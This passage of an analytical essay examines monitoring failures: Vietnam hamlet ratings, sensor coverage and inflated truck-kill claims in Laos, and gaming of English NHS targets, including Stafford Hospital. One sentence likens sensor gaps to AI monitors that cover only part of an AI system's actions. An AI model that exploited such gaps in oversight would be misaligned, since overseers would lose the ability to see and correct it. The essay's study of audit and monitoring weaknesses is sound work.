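Agreement was best on things people could see and count. The advisers' grades on military incidents had a correlation of .51 with the chiefs' and .54 with the analysts'. Agreement on education was also fairly good, which Pool and colleagues attributed to the ease of counting pupils and classrooms. On the quality of local government, the correlation with villagers was zero, and on misconduct by friendly troops it was slightly negative in all three comparisons. An official in Saigon who wanted to know where soldiers were turning villagers against the government could learn almost nothing from the advisers' answers.

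Some of the disagreement came from the worksheet. Of the 40 advisers, 28 had trouble fitting what they saw into its categories. A few gave hamlets an E for health because no mobile medical team had visited, although a good government clinic was a short ride away. The full instructions allowed a higher grade in such cases, but many advisers relied on the worksheet alone. The advisers spent from 45 minutes to 40 hours a month completing it, and a third of them visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets each month.

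### Why the testers called it "basically sound"

Pool and colleagues nevertheless judged the system "basically sound" for the country as a whole and down to the district level. They considered it reasonably reliable for tracking security trends but were less sure about development, and they advised against relying on individual indicators for a single hamlet.

Most of the advisers' overall grades were within one letter of the comparison grades. For villagers' grades the figure was 68.9%, but by the study's calculation chance alone would have produced 66.8%. Advisers gave nearly all the hamlets a B, C or D, so a C for every hamlet would have been within one letter of the adviser's grade 99% of the time.

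A better argument was that the comparison ratings contained errors too. Two imperfect raters usually agree with each other less than either agrees with the facts. If the advisers and the analysts were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, a correlation of .53 between their security ratings would imply a correlation of about .73 between each group's ratings and the truth, since .73 × .73 is about .53. That would make the security ratings fairly accurate.

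But the errors were probably related. Three-quarters of the advisers named the South Vietnamese district chief as one of their sources, and 45% named village and hamlet chiefs. If an adviser repeated a hamlet chief's mistake, their answers would have matched even though both were wrong. The analysts had also used the interviews with chiefs to assign their own grades. These shared sources may help explain why the advisers agreed so much more with chiefs than with villagers, although villagers also knew less about many of the subjects.

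The correlations might have been higher if the study had covered the whole country, including the missing E and VC hamlets, because raters agree more easily when some places are obviously much worse than others. But without those hamlets, the study provides no direct evidence about the advisers' accuracy in the places where they had the most trouble getting information.

Pool and colleagues said they had tested reliability but not validity, because they had no definitive measure of pacification to check the ratings against. Where advisers and chiefs disagreed about development, they thought the advisers might well be right. They recommended five or six detailed case studies of hamlets and the advisers who graded them, to find out which side knew more.

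### Whether advisers inflated the grades

The study's summary also states that advisers were not inflating their ratings. All 40 said they tried to report honestly, and only one said he considered how his superior would receive his grades. The provincial officials who wrote advisers' performance reviews denied using the grades in those reviews. Two advisers said a district chief had pressed them to change a rating and that they had refused. Ratings did not climb steadily during an adviser's tour.

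Yet overall, the advisers were more optimistic than the other raters. Their average grade for a district was more than one letter above the analysts' in 7 of the 28 districts and more than one letter below in only one. The difference came from the development indicators. On security, the advisers were no more optimistic than the other raters, and perhaps slightly less so.

Pool and colleagues thought that some of this optimism might reflect better knowledge, because advisers who used many sources of information were more likely to be optimists, but that finding rested on 3 of 7 advisers in one group and 1 of 6 in another. Knowledge of Vietnamese made a bigger difference. Six of the 12 advisers who did not speak it gave grades well above the analysts', compared with 1 of the 16 who spoke it. None of the nine districts with a civilian adviser on the team had inflated grades by this standard,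 while 7 of the other 19 did. These numbers are small too, but they suggest that some officers gave high marks because they did not know what villagers were unhappy about, rather than to please a superior.

Length of service is harder to interpret. Only 1 of 11 advisers in their first three months was well above the analysts, against 4 of 13 who had served more than seven months. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't fit well with the summary's statement that there was no evidence that advisers grew more optimistic over a tour. Pool and colleagues conceded in the body of the study that advisers might not be reporting some declines.

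Their conclusion is compatible with Moïse's view that officers often pushed the ratings up. Moïse considers the system's whole history, whereas the interviews took place in its first year, when little depended on a district's grades. Only 4 of the 18 provincial headquarters that the teams visited put definite emphasis on the report, and commanders hardly used it to make decisions. Pool and colleagues warned that superiors might start judging advisers by their grades as the system became more prominent, and recommended written rules that would reward candour and accuracy instead. The interviews also provide little evidence about Vietnamese influence, because a district chief who could decide what an adviser heard did not have to press him to change a grade.

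### What the percentages left out

Washington mostly saw the results as national totals. Moïse reprints the number of hamlets in each category and the number of people living in them, from which it is possible to calculate the share graded A to C in several ways:

| | Share of classified hamlets | Share if "Other" hamlets are included | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 40% | None listed | 55% |
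| January 1968 | 45% | 42% | 62% |
| May 1968 | 40% | 37% | 56% |
| January 1969 | 60% | 53% | 70% |
| Early 1970 | 81% | None listed | 90%, including cities |

Unlike the estimates of enemy strength, the system could register bad news. The share of hamlets graded A to C fell by five percentage points after the Tet Offensive, when the communists had in fact extended their control.

In January 1969, the share of hamlets counted as secure depended heavily on the choice of denominator. Of the 11,347 hamlets with a grade or a VC label, 6,851, or 60%, were in the secure categories, A to C. Officials listed another 1,668 hamlets as "Other", which in most cases probably meant that nobody had evaluated them. If none of those was secure, the true share was 6,851 out of 13,015, or 53%. If all of them were, it was 65%. Since January 1968, the secure share had risen by 15 points with the "Other" hamlets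 left out of the denominator, but by only 11 points with them included. Pool and colleagues had correctly argued that a steady optimistic bias would not distort trends, but the number of unevaluated hamlets was not steady.

The government's share of the population was higher than its share of hamlets because the hamlets it controlled tended to be larger. Moïse notes that almost everyone had fled some Viet Cong areas, mainly to escape American and South Vietnamese bombing and shelling. People who moved from there to a B hamlet raised the share of the population under government control, even if the government had gained no hamlets. The rise from 70% to 90% in the last year of the table is also overstated, because the 1970 figure includes people in cities and the 1969 figure does not.

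Finally, the combined share of hamlets graded A, B or C shows how widely the government's control had spread but not how strong it was. In early 1970, 81% of hamlets had one of these grades, and fewer than 4% had an A. Under its "fast-and-thin" pacification policy, the government was trying to establish at least superficial control in as many hamlets as possible before strengthening its hold on any of them. An A was also very hard to earn, and some advisers had remarked that many parts of the United States would struggle to get one for development.

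### The redesign of 1970

By 1968 officials had many complaints about the system. More than 250 advisers graded hamlets subjectively, so the same conditions could earn different grades in different districts. The system also did not cover the land between hamlets. An agency of the Joint Chiefs of Staff later described both problems as serious disadvantages. Headquarters ran a revised version, HES-70, alongside the original for six months, then switched to it fully in January 1970.

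The adviser now reported facts instead of choosing grades. One question, for instance, distinguished between attacks by mortars and other weapons, ground assaults that the defenders had beaten off, and ground assaults that had overrun their position. A glossary added in 1971 defined "regularly" as more than half the time and "sporadically" as one to three times a month. Other questions covered each village as a whole, to bring thinly populated land into the system.

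A computer in Saigon then converted the answers about each hamlet into a grade using Bayesian probability, a method for revising odds as new evidence comes in. The calculation relied on experts' opinions about 19 aspects of pacification. Suppose the experts believed a ground assault was four times as likely in a D hamlet as in a B hamlet. If the two grades had seemed equally likely beforehand, one reported assault would make D four times as likely as B. The computer could then revise the odds again for the next answer. In January 1971 officials changed the scoring to give more weight to political matters, including terrorism and the Viet Cong's local organisation.

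Advisers were not supposed to know how their answers would affect the score. Cooper and colleagues, who visited Vietnam in 1971, thought this secrecy kept advisers from tailoring their answers to produce the grade they had in mind. They also thought factual questions made reports more uniform and easier to verify. But even without knowing the scoring rules, any adviser could guess that reporting an assault would not improve a hamlet's grade, and could leave it out.

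Because of this secrecy, advisers were not supposed to know which answers had caused a hamlet's bad score, so they had little idea what to fix. Experienced advisers could also make little use of local knowledge that did not fit the questions. Cooper and colleagues recommended keeping a system of this kind but adding written assessments by well-qualified observers and separate intelligence reports on the enemy's plans.

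The redesign probably reduced inconsistency between districts, since one set of rules replaced hundreds of personal interpretations. But this is an inference from the design and the opinion of informed visitors. Nobody seems to have repeated the 1967 comparison with villagers and chiefs, so we can't tell whether the poor agreement on development improved. The change also makes the growth of government control in 1969 harder to measure, because the grades at the start and end of that year came from different methods. After the American advisers left in 1972, South Vietnamese officials supplied the reports until the series ended in January 1974. They were now describing their own government's performance, and uniform scoring could not protect against bias in what they reported.

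### Second visits and attitude surveys

Komer, who ran the pacification programme until 1968, checked the grades through a small team, the Pacification Studies Group, which he used almost as a personal staff. Many of its American officers had been outstanding province or district advisers. The group could send Vietnamese researchers to a district to answer the official questions again, and it could survey the inhabitants and compare their attitudes with the hamlet's rating.

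A second set of answers tested reliability, much as the Simulmatics study had. The surveys could have provided some evidence about validity, because popular support was a large part of what pacification meant. Advisers had complained in 1967 that the worksheet gave them no way to record loyalty to the government. Cooper and colleagues explain how the surveys worked but report no results from them, so there is no good evidence that they made the ratings more accurate or changed anyone's decisions. People in a war zone might also have hesitated to tell a stranger what they thought of the government.

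The group belonged to the organisation whose progress it was checking, and its position depended heavily on Komer. After he left, its work became more routine. At about the same time, the American embassy's own network of provincial reporters, which had sent assessments to Washington since 1964, began to decline. By 1971 only one junior officer remained. Cooper and colleagues advised that in any future conflict the senior American official should set up a small group of monitors outside the normal chain of command.

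### Critics and later users

Some American staff officers told the Simulmatics teams that computers could not measure this type of war, or that they did not trust the ratings. Komer replied in 1971 that such critics really objected to how people had used national totals "in simplistic fashion to advance the notion of 'progress'", and he admitted that there was a lot of truth in that objection. His defence is persuasive on security, where the advisers and the other raters agreed moderately well. It is weaker on development, which made up half of every overall grade until 1970.

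Kalyvas and Kocher (2009) later used the data in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* to study where each side killed civilians. The insurgents targeted individuals mostly in places where they had the upper hand but not complete control. South Vietnamese and American forces used indiscriminate violence mostly in the areas where insurgent control was strongest. Both kinds of violence were less common in the most contested places.

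This pattern matched existing theories of civil war, which is some evidence that the ratings captured real differences in control. If advisers had simply given worse grades to more violent places, violence would have increased steadily from the best grades to the worst. Researchers are also in a better position than McNamara was. They can compare thousands of hamlets, so it matters less if all the grades are somewhat too high, and no adviser's career depends on their findings. They still have to allow for errors that varied by district, such as those linked to an adviser's command of Vietnamese.

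Kalyvas and Kocher also warn against treating violent events as a simple indicator of conflict. Their warning applies to the original worksheet, which gave a hamlet an A on that indicator for a month without incidents. Advisers, chiefs and analysts agreed more about incidents than about almost anything else, but a hamlet could be quiet because the government protected it, because neither side was strong enough to risk killing people there, or because the Viet Cong already controlled it and had no need to attack.

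## Automated sensors and truck counts in Laos, 1967–1972

The hamlet ratings depended on what an American adviser had seen or heard and chose to report. From December 1967, the US Air Force ran a system in neighbouring Laos that used automated sensors to collect its initial evidence. North Vietnam moved troops and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and footpaths through the Laotian jungle. Laos was officially neutral, and the United States would not send regular ground troops to cut the trail. The trail was also hard to find from the air. North Vietnamese soldiers wove treetops together to hide exposed stretches of road (Rosenau, 2001, *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*). In 1965, the American ambassador to Laos reported that one road was invisible even from a slow helicopter.

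By 1966 McNamara, whose demand for statistics had already shaped reporting in South Vietnam, had lost faith in the bombing of the North. Over his senior commanders' objections, he adopted a proposal by university scientists for a barrier of mines and electronic sensors. The mines did little good, and by mid-1968 the sensors were used mainly to find targets for aircraft. The Air Force called the sensor system Igloo White. From late 1968 it used the system in Commando Hunt, a series of seven bombing campaigns against the trail.

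### From a vibration to a target

*Igloo White* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004) puts the network at about 20,000 sensors. Aircraft dropped most of them in strings along the roads. That figure is probably a total for several years, since the batteries ran down after a few weeks. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, counts just over 800 sensors in the main field during the 1970–71 dry season.

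Seismic sensors detected ground vibration, and acoustic sensors contained microphones. Aircraft circling overhead relayed the sensors' radio signals to a surveillance center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Two IBM 360-65 computers there (cut to one in 1970 to save money), the most powerful then available, matched each signal to a place on the map. *Igloo White* (Caine, 1970), an Air Force report from the middle of the campaign, describes the printout that analysts used. Every five minutes, the computer listed how often each sensor had gone off in each of the previous 40 minutes. Specialists who listened to the microphones could add a letter, such as T for truck or V for voices.

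The analyst then had to infer what had moved. Wind, thunder and frogs could set off a sensor, but they would seldom set off a whole string in order. If two sensors half a mile apart went off three minutes apart, a truck was probably travelling at ten miles an hour and would reach a point two miles further on in another twelve minutes. From November 1969, a team at the center used such estimates to direct air strikes. A marker called the "worm" moved along a map on their screen at the convoy's estimated speed, and they gave the pilots a time and a place to drop their bombs.

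The pilots often saw no trucks. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that the sensors could identify only a zone with trucks somewhere in it, so aircraft scattered small bombs over an area about 3,000 feet long. Up to mid-January 1970, nobody had observed the results of 64% of the fast jets' strikes, mainly because of the weather. Poor visibility could make the claims too low as well as too high. On 11 January, the crews reported four fires and one silenced gun from 23 attacks. Photographs later indicated 19 destroyed trucks, but nobody credited them to the strikes.

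The traffic counts were more reliable. In 1969 Seventh Air Force, which directed the air war over Laos, compared the analysts' counts with sightings by forward air controllers, pilots who looked for targets and guided other aircraft to them. The numbers were very close, though the analysts slightly overcounted large convoys. The controllers had no obvious reason to make the analysts look good, but some may have known what to expect because the center sent them sensor reports. The comparison also covered only roads with sensors.

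### How a hit became a destroyed truck

Aircrews, not sensors, supplied the counts of wrecked trucks, and they found most of their targets without the Igloo White sensor system. In the 1968–69 campaign, sensors contributed to only about a quarter of the crews' claims of trucks destroyed or damaged.

Crews of the AC-130 gunship, a transport plane with side-firing cannon and infrared and low-light cameras, claimed 12,741 trucks in 1970–71, 61% of the total for all aircraft. Until May 1971 they could count a truck as destroyed if they saw a 40-millimetre shell hit it, even if the truck did not burn or explode, and as damaged if a shell landed just short. The Air Force's general definition of a destroyed truck was much stricter and required that the vehicle be beyond use or repair. A load of rice might absorb most of a shell's blast, but the crew would still report the truck as destroyed.

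In April 1971 Seventh Air Force held a conference with some of the crews and concluded that they were reporting honestly under a questionable rule. From 1 May a truck had to explode or keep burning to count as destroyed. Any other direct hit counted as damage, and near misses no longer counted. On 12 May a gunship fired at eight old American trucks on an army range and hit all but one. The two that carried fuel burned. Direct hits caused anything from a repairable hole to extensive damage, while near misses did little except puncture tires. The test supported the new rule, but the ground was muddy that day, and near misses might have done more harm on a dry road.

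The new criteria hardly changed the published total. Nalty writes that they removed about 1,500 trucks, or roughly 7%, from the season's claims. The most important correction moved trucks from "destroyed" to "damaged", which didn't affect the total because it included both.

Crews also tried to record their hits on videotape, and photo interpreters could confirm no more than half of them. The other half were not necessarily false, because fires and explosions blinded the cameras, making the tape least useful when the crew had the best evidence of a destroyed truck. Officers who knew the campaign well disagreed about the claims. Lieutenant Colonel Vaughn Gallacher, who had worked in an air control center, called them "impossible to prove". Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, was sure of his own unit's claims because it counted only trucks that blew up or burned.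 Gunship crews had used a looser rule throughout the 1970–71 dry season.

### The totals and their critics

Traffic on the trail was heaviest in the dry season, from about November to May. Seventh Air Force reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71. In April 1971 the staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote that most American officials did not take such figures seriously. Even Air Force officers generally discounted them by about 30%. The staff added that the latest total greatly exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. The CIA thought reports from its agents among the enemy refuted the claims. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency adopted a formula that cut the pilots' figures by 75%, a discount that Air & Space Forces Magazine calls arbitrary.

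Seventh Air Force's truck claims are hard to believe. In less than seven months of the 1970–71 season, it claimed to have hit 20,926 trucks. At the end of that season, analysts at Nakhon Phanom estimated that the North Vietnamese had about 3,375 trucks working in southern Laos, roughly a sixth of the number claimed. A year's losses can exceed the number of trucks a country has at any one time, because new trucks arrive and crews can hit a repaired truck again. But according to Nalty, North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970. General William Momyer, who had commanded Seventh Air Force until 1968, later said that claims had at times been double the enemy's entire stock.

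The Air Force historian Eduard Mark has partly defended the figures. He found a rough match between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He thought the discrepancy was too small to justify dismissing the claims, but he did not think the match proved them. His comparison appears to leave out trucks that crews reported as damaged, and leaving them out would bring the claims closer to the imports. North Vietnam also had reasons to import trucks other than replacing losses. It ordered many more in 1971, and 80% of the Soviet ones arrived at least six weeks before its offensive of March 1972. Nalty thinks these trucks were more likely preparation for that offensive than replacements.

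The critics could be wrong too. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that CIA reports were not always accurate and that politics may have influenced the Senate staff. In its view, the people who ran air operations tended to claim too much, and intelligence officers tended to confirm too little.

Trucks were a proxy for supplies, and estimates of how much of the supplies got through differed even more widely. Seventh Air Force first reported that 11.7% of the 60,158 tons that entered Laos in the 1970–71 season had got through. Momyer later put the share at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who had analysed the war for the Pentagon, thought that more than two-thirds of the cargo sent down the trail over the whole campaign had reached the battlefield.

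### What a discount can repair

Applied to all three dry seasons, the two discounts give very different totals:

| Dry season | Claimed destroyed or damaged | After a 30% discount | After a 75% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

A discount that is right on average corrects the total but can't show which claims are false. Suppose two squadrons each claim 100 trucks, but one has destroyed 90 and the other 10. A 50% discount gives the correct total of 100 but credits each squadron with 50, so a commander still couldn't tell which squadron to copy. A fixed discount also leaves the trend unchanged. In every column of the table, the figure more than triples in two years, and the discount can't show whether crews were hitting more trucks or counting them more generously.

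This mattered because the Air Force used the claims to compare aircraft. In 1970–71, AC-130 gunship crews claimed 9.7 trucks for every sortie that attacked trucks, and F-4 fighter crews claimed 0.3. Cutting both figures by 75% still leaves the gunship's about 30 times as high. The gunship probably was better for this work, since it could circle over a road and had several ways of finding a truck in the dark. But its crews could also watch individual shells land and claim a truck for each hit, while F-4 crews often bombed places they could not see. The Air Force decided to enlarge the AC-130 fleet from 12 to 18 despite the dispute over the crews' claims.

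Inspecting a random sample of claims from each type of aircraft would have produced an error rate for each type. In Laos this would have meant sending people to look at the wrecks. Small teams of American and South Vietnamese soldiers crossed the border on reconnaissance, but the enemy reacted quickly and the teams had to fight their way out. Many people would probably have died collecting a sample on the trail large enough to settle the argument. Rosenau suggests using special forces in future wars to confirm that air strikes have destroyed important targets.

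### Routes without sensors

The North Vietnamese knew about the sensors. They destroyed some of them, drove animals up the trail to set off others, and hung buckets of urine in the trees, presumably to fool the chemical detectors that Americans called "people sniffers". One of their generals believed his side could recognise an aircraft planting sensors by its shallower dive. Nalty suggests they could then have deceived a sensor by playing a recording of truck noises. Nobody seems to know how often such tricks worked.

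Roads without sensors were a more serious problem. The trail eventually had as many as 12,000 miles of roads and paths, and at the height of the bombing the North Vietnamese were adding a mile or two of road a day. Pilots had to fly straight and level at low altitude to plant sensors, and in February 1971 anti-aircraft fire forced Seventh Air Force to temporarily stop planting them near two of the main passes from North Vietnam. Some of the gaps were therefore in places the North Vietnamese most wanted to protect, just as the testers of the hamlet ratings had been unable to visit the most dangerous hamlets.

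After January 1972 the sensors registered a large drop in truck traffic through southern Laos. At the end of March North Vietnam invaded the South, and some of its tanks had come all the way down the trail undetected. Part of the drop may have been real, because many of the supplies for the invasion were already in place. But the readings would have dropped whether the traffic had stopped or moved to other roads.

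General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, asked how his staff had missed so many tanks, trucks and guns. One of his analysts, C. V. Sturdevant, replied that much of it had probably travelled on roads the Americans didn't know about, and he did not blame the sensors themselves. The mistake had been to assume that the sensors covered enough of the road network, when they covered only the part the Air Force had found.

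Automation removed one weakness of the hamlet ratings, because nobody in the field could choose to leave a convoy out of a report. Analysts in Thailand still had to interpret the signals, and aircrews still judged their own success. The enemy could also move to a road without sensors. AI monitors have a similar problem when they cover only some of what an AI system does. Sturdevant thought that thorough scouting, many more sensors and a larger surveillance center could have detected the build-up of 1972, but that in Laos this would have been too expensive and taken too many lives.

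## Targets in English hospitals and police forces, 1997–2026

The National Health Service (NHS) provides free, tax-funded care across the United Kingdom, and for decades it rationed operations by making people wait. After seeing a family doctor, patients waited for a specialist, then again for a hospital bed. In the early 1990s the wait for a bed could exceed two years. Tony Blair's Labour party won the 1997 election partly by promising to shorten these waits, and his government later made hospital managers' jobs depend on waiting-time figures. It also set targets for the police. Hospitals and police forces reported on themselves, much as aircrews had in Laos, but in England outsiders could also survey patients, visit wards and ask the public about crime.

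### Stars and sanctions

From 2000 the government set a maximum wait for hospital admission and lowered it in steps, from 18 months by March 2001 to six months by the end of 2005. The health economics organisation OHE records a further cut to 18 weeks in 2008. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, and ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes.

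Each year officials combined performance on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of them "key", into a single rating of zero to three stars for each trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals or other services). *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes five annual sets of ratings, the last published in July 2005, when the system covered about 600 organisations. Managers of trusts that did badly risked dismissal and public shaming, while trusts that did well gained more freedom from central control.

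The reported figures improved sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients in emergency departments spent more than four hours there, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. In 1999–2000, some ambulance trusts reached only 40% of the most urgent calls in time, but three years later even the worst reached nearly 70%. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, where governments had not adopted star ratings.

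### How trusts met the targets

In a longer article, *What's measured is what matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood collected evidence of gaming. The clearest example came from ambulance response times. In accurate records, the number of calls answered falls unevenly with each extra minute, without a jump at eight. Some trusts' figures showed a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it, which strongly implied that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as meeting the eight-minute target. Inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance trusts. They could see the spike in the trusts' own figures, without a second measurement, but a trust that spread its false times more evenly would have been harder to catch.

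Other trusts allegedly moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns. This made responses in towns faster, so the reported improvement was real, but rural patients waited longer. Trusts also disagreed about which calls were life-threatening, and the share they classed that way ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some patients in urgent need got lower priority than less serious cases that had been classed as life-threatening.

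Emergency departments had several ways to meet the four-hour target. Many patients left just before the limit, though the peak was much less pronounced than the one in the ambulance figures. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for each emergency admission, and some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

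The worst documented harm came from a target for new eye patients. One large hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. The multitask model predicts this kind of neglect when an employer rewards only part of a job.

Patient surveys offered an independent check on the four-hour figures. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that they had dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients said their visit had taken four hours or less. Patients may misjudge how long they waited. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so survey responses also showed an improvement, though a smaller one than the official figures did.

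Nobody systematically audited the figures behind the ratings. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" and suspect that ministers preferred not to look. When auditors spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002, they found errors in at least one indicator at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. These checks were too few to show how common cheating was nationally, and they could not detect neglect of work that no target covered. One study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care units.

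Bevan and Hood did not want to abolish targets, because they thought the alternatives had serious problems too. They recommended regular audits of the data, random visits and some uncertainty about what assessors would measure and when. They gave the example of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on deaths, applied to the old records, would have singled him out in 1988. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so he could probably have stayed below the check's threshold if he had known it.

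### The comparison with Scotland

Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real. One way to find out was to compare England with Scotland, where health policy had been much the same until 1999. Scotland then gained control of its own health service and did not adopt the English system of published ratings and sanctions. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared how waiting lists changed in the two countries. They estimated that the English policy cut the number of people waiting more than six months by about 20%, and the number waiting a year or more by about 60%.

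Their next study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), used hospital records to measure how long treated patients had waited. It took the change in England after 2000 and subtracted the change in Scotland:

effect of the targets = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

On this measure the targets reduced the average wait by 13 days. They reduced the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeded, by 55 days. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer. English hospitals also admitted 11% more non-emergency patients than they would have without the policy, so they had not shortened waits simply by treating fewer people.

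Much of this estimated effect reflects longer waits in Scotland. After allowing for a shared time trend, the regression shows Scotland's average wait rising by 12 days and England's falling by less than one. At the 90th percentile, Scotland's rose by 48 days and England's fell by seven. The size of the effect therefore depends on whether English waits would otherwise have lengthened as Scottish ones did. Some evidence suggests they would have, because average waits in the two countries had moved in parallel before 1999, and Wales and Northern Ireland later followed a path like Scotland's. England's health budget may have grown faster, but adjusting for spending and staffing made the estimated effect slightly larger.

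Propper and colleagues also looked for the harm critics expected. They found no fall in emergency admissions and no sign that hospitals had discharged patients earlier or made urgent cases wait behind routine ones. Death rates did not rise, and some outcomes improved. Hospitals did remove or suspend some patients from their lists to meet the targets, apparently without damaging their health. Davies writes in *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog* that there is good evidence the four-hour target substantially reduced deaths.

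These findings are compatible with the gaming that Bevan and Hood describe. Twenty-five people losing their sight in one eye clinic would not affect national death rates, and Propper and colleagues did not study ambulances. Waiting for admission was also unusually well suited to a target, because patients cared about the wait itself and hospitals recorded its start and end dates. The evidence that the targets shortened long waits is strong, but it is of little use for judging whether a hospital with good waiting times was safe.

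### Stafford Hospital

Between 2005 and 2009 many patients at Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, received appalling care. Some had no help to eat, drink or reach a toilet. The Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, was cutting staff to save money and applying to become a foundation trust, which would give it more independence. It became one on 1 February 2008. Less than seven weeks later the Healthcare Commission, then the national regulator of health care quality, began investigating it.

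Inspectors had found many of Mid Staffordshire's problems years earlier. A review published in January 2002 reported too few nurses, poor clinical data and dirty wards, and junior staff believed that targets and finances came before the quality of care. Yet the trust was performing well on the indicators, and its death rate after hip fractures was significantly lower than at comparable hospitals. Its star rating did give a warning by falling to zero in 2004, but partly because the trust had missed the deadline for submitting a plan to improve clinical quality. Later the regulator relied heavily on trusts to declare whether they met its standards, and in 2006 Mid Staffordshire's internal auditors criticised the accuracy of the trust's declarations.

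Death rates were a stronger warning. A hospital's standardised mortality ratio compares the number of patients who died with the number expected from their diagnoses, ages and other characteristics. A ratio of 120 means 20% more deaths than expected. In April 2007 the health data company Dr Foster published ratios for hospitals across the country, and Mid Staffordshire's was among the highest. A later analysis found that the trust's ratio had been high in almost every quarter since 1996.

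The trust and the regional health authority that supervised it blamed coding, the way clerks recorded each patient's condition. If clerks leave out serious illnesses, the expected number of deaths is too low, which makes the ratio too high. The suspicion was reasonable, because an audit in January 2007 had found errors in 20% of the trust's coding. The authority commissioned university researchers to examine the method, and in June 2008 its board treated their provisional report as a reason to disregard the ratios. Nobody from the authority had gone to the wards to see whether patients were receiving proper care. Its former chief executive, Cynthia Bower, later acknowledged that watching the care and interviewing patients might have revealed what the Healthcare Commission found.

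The commission also received alerts about individual conditions and operations. When its staff reviewed the alerts for Mid Staffordshire in January 2008, they found possible innocent explanations for several, such as miscoded operations or patients counted twice. But the number of alerts increasingly worried them, and they asked the trust for more information. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, by researchers from the group that runs one set of alerts, calls the system critical in triggering the investigation. A system that checks 122 diagnoses and procedures every month at every general hospital in England will produce some alerts by chance, so a cluster at one trust is better evidence than any single alert.

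Patients, relatives and nurses saw the harm before any statistician did. Two nurses complained in 2005. In 2007 Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, reported among other things that senior colleagues were making staff falsify waiting times to avoid breaching the four-hour target. That year's patient survey put the trust among the worst fifth in the country. Julie Bailey, whose mother had died in the hospital in November 2007, founded a campaign that gathered other families' accounts. A public inquiry led by Robert Francis reported in 2013 that the authorities had trusted assurances from the people running the hospital more readily than evidence to the contrary. The death rates gave officials good reason to go to the wards and find out what was wrong, which the rates themselves could not show.

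### A risk score for hospitals

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) replaced the Healthcare Commission in 2009, with Bower as its first chief executive. It oversaw more than 30,000 providers of health and social care, too many for it to inspect each one often. Hospitals could also prepare for inspections. An interviewee quoted in *Accounting for failure* described hospitals treating visiting inspectors like royalty and sending "people who are a bit smelly" away for the day. By 2013 several official reviews had called the CQC's methods inadequate, according to *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*

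That year the CQC introduced larger specialist inspection teams and a statistical tool called Intelligent Monitoring, meant to help it decide where to send them. The tool used about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys, reports from whistleblowers and flu vaccination among staff. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. The CQC added up the scores and divided by the worst possible total:

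risk score = sum of the indicator scores ÷ (2 × number of indicators)

A trust with nine indicators at risk and three at elevated risk out of 150 would have scored (9 + 6) ÷ 300, or 5%, putting it in the third-highest of six risk bands. Every indicator had the same weight, as in the original hamlet ratings in Vietnam. A trust with elevated risks on two measures of deaths, and no other problems, would have scored 1.3% and been placed in the lowest-risk band.

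In *Intelligent Monitoring?* (2016), Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues tested whether the score predicted what inspectors found. They matched each of the 103 hospital trust inspections that the CQC had completed and published in the first two years with the trust's most recent score before the visit. As the CQC did, they counted the top three bands as high risk.

| Risk before inspection | Rated Good or Outstanding | Rated Requires improvement or Inadequate |
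|---|---|---|
| High | 11 | 39 |
| Low | 10 | 43 |

The tool was right about 49 of 103 trusts (47.6%). Inspectors gave poor ratings to 78% of the trusts it scored as high-risk and 81% of those it scored as low-risk, so the score did not help identify which trusts would be rated poorly. Predicting a poor rating for every trust would have been right 80% of the time.

The score was slightly better at identifying the worst trusts. Inspectors rated 13 trusts Inadequate, and six of these had been in the highest risk band, as had 21 of the other 90 trusts. Trusts in that band were therefore more than twice as likely as the rest to be rated Inadequate, though with so few cases this could be chance. A regulator that inspected only that band would still have missed seven of the 13.

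Griffiths and colleagues could not tell why the tool failed. Equal weighting may have given the useful indicators too little influence, or figures for a whole trust may have hidden one bad department. The inspectors' ratings may also have been unreliable, or the two methods may have measured different things. The scores were public, so inspectors could have known them before they visited. If that influenced their ratings, it presumably brought them closer to the scores, which makes the poor match more striking.

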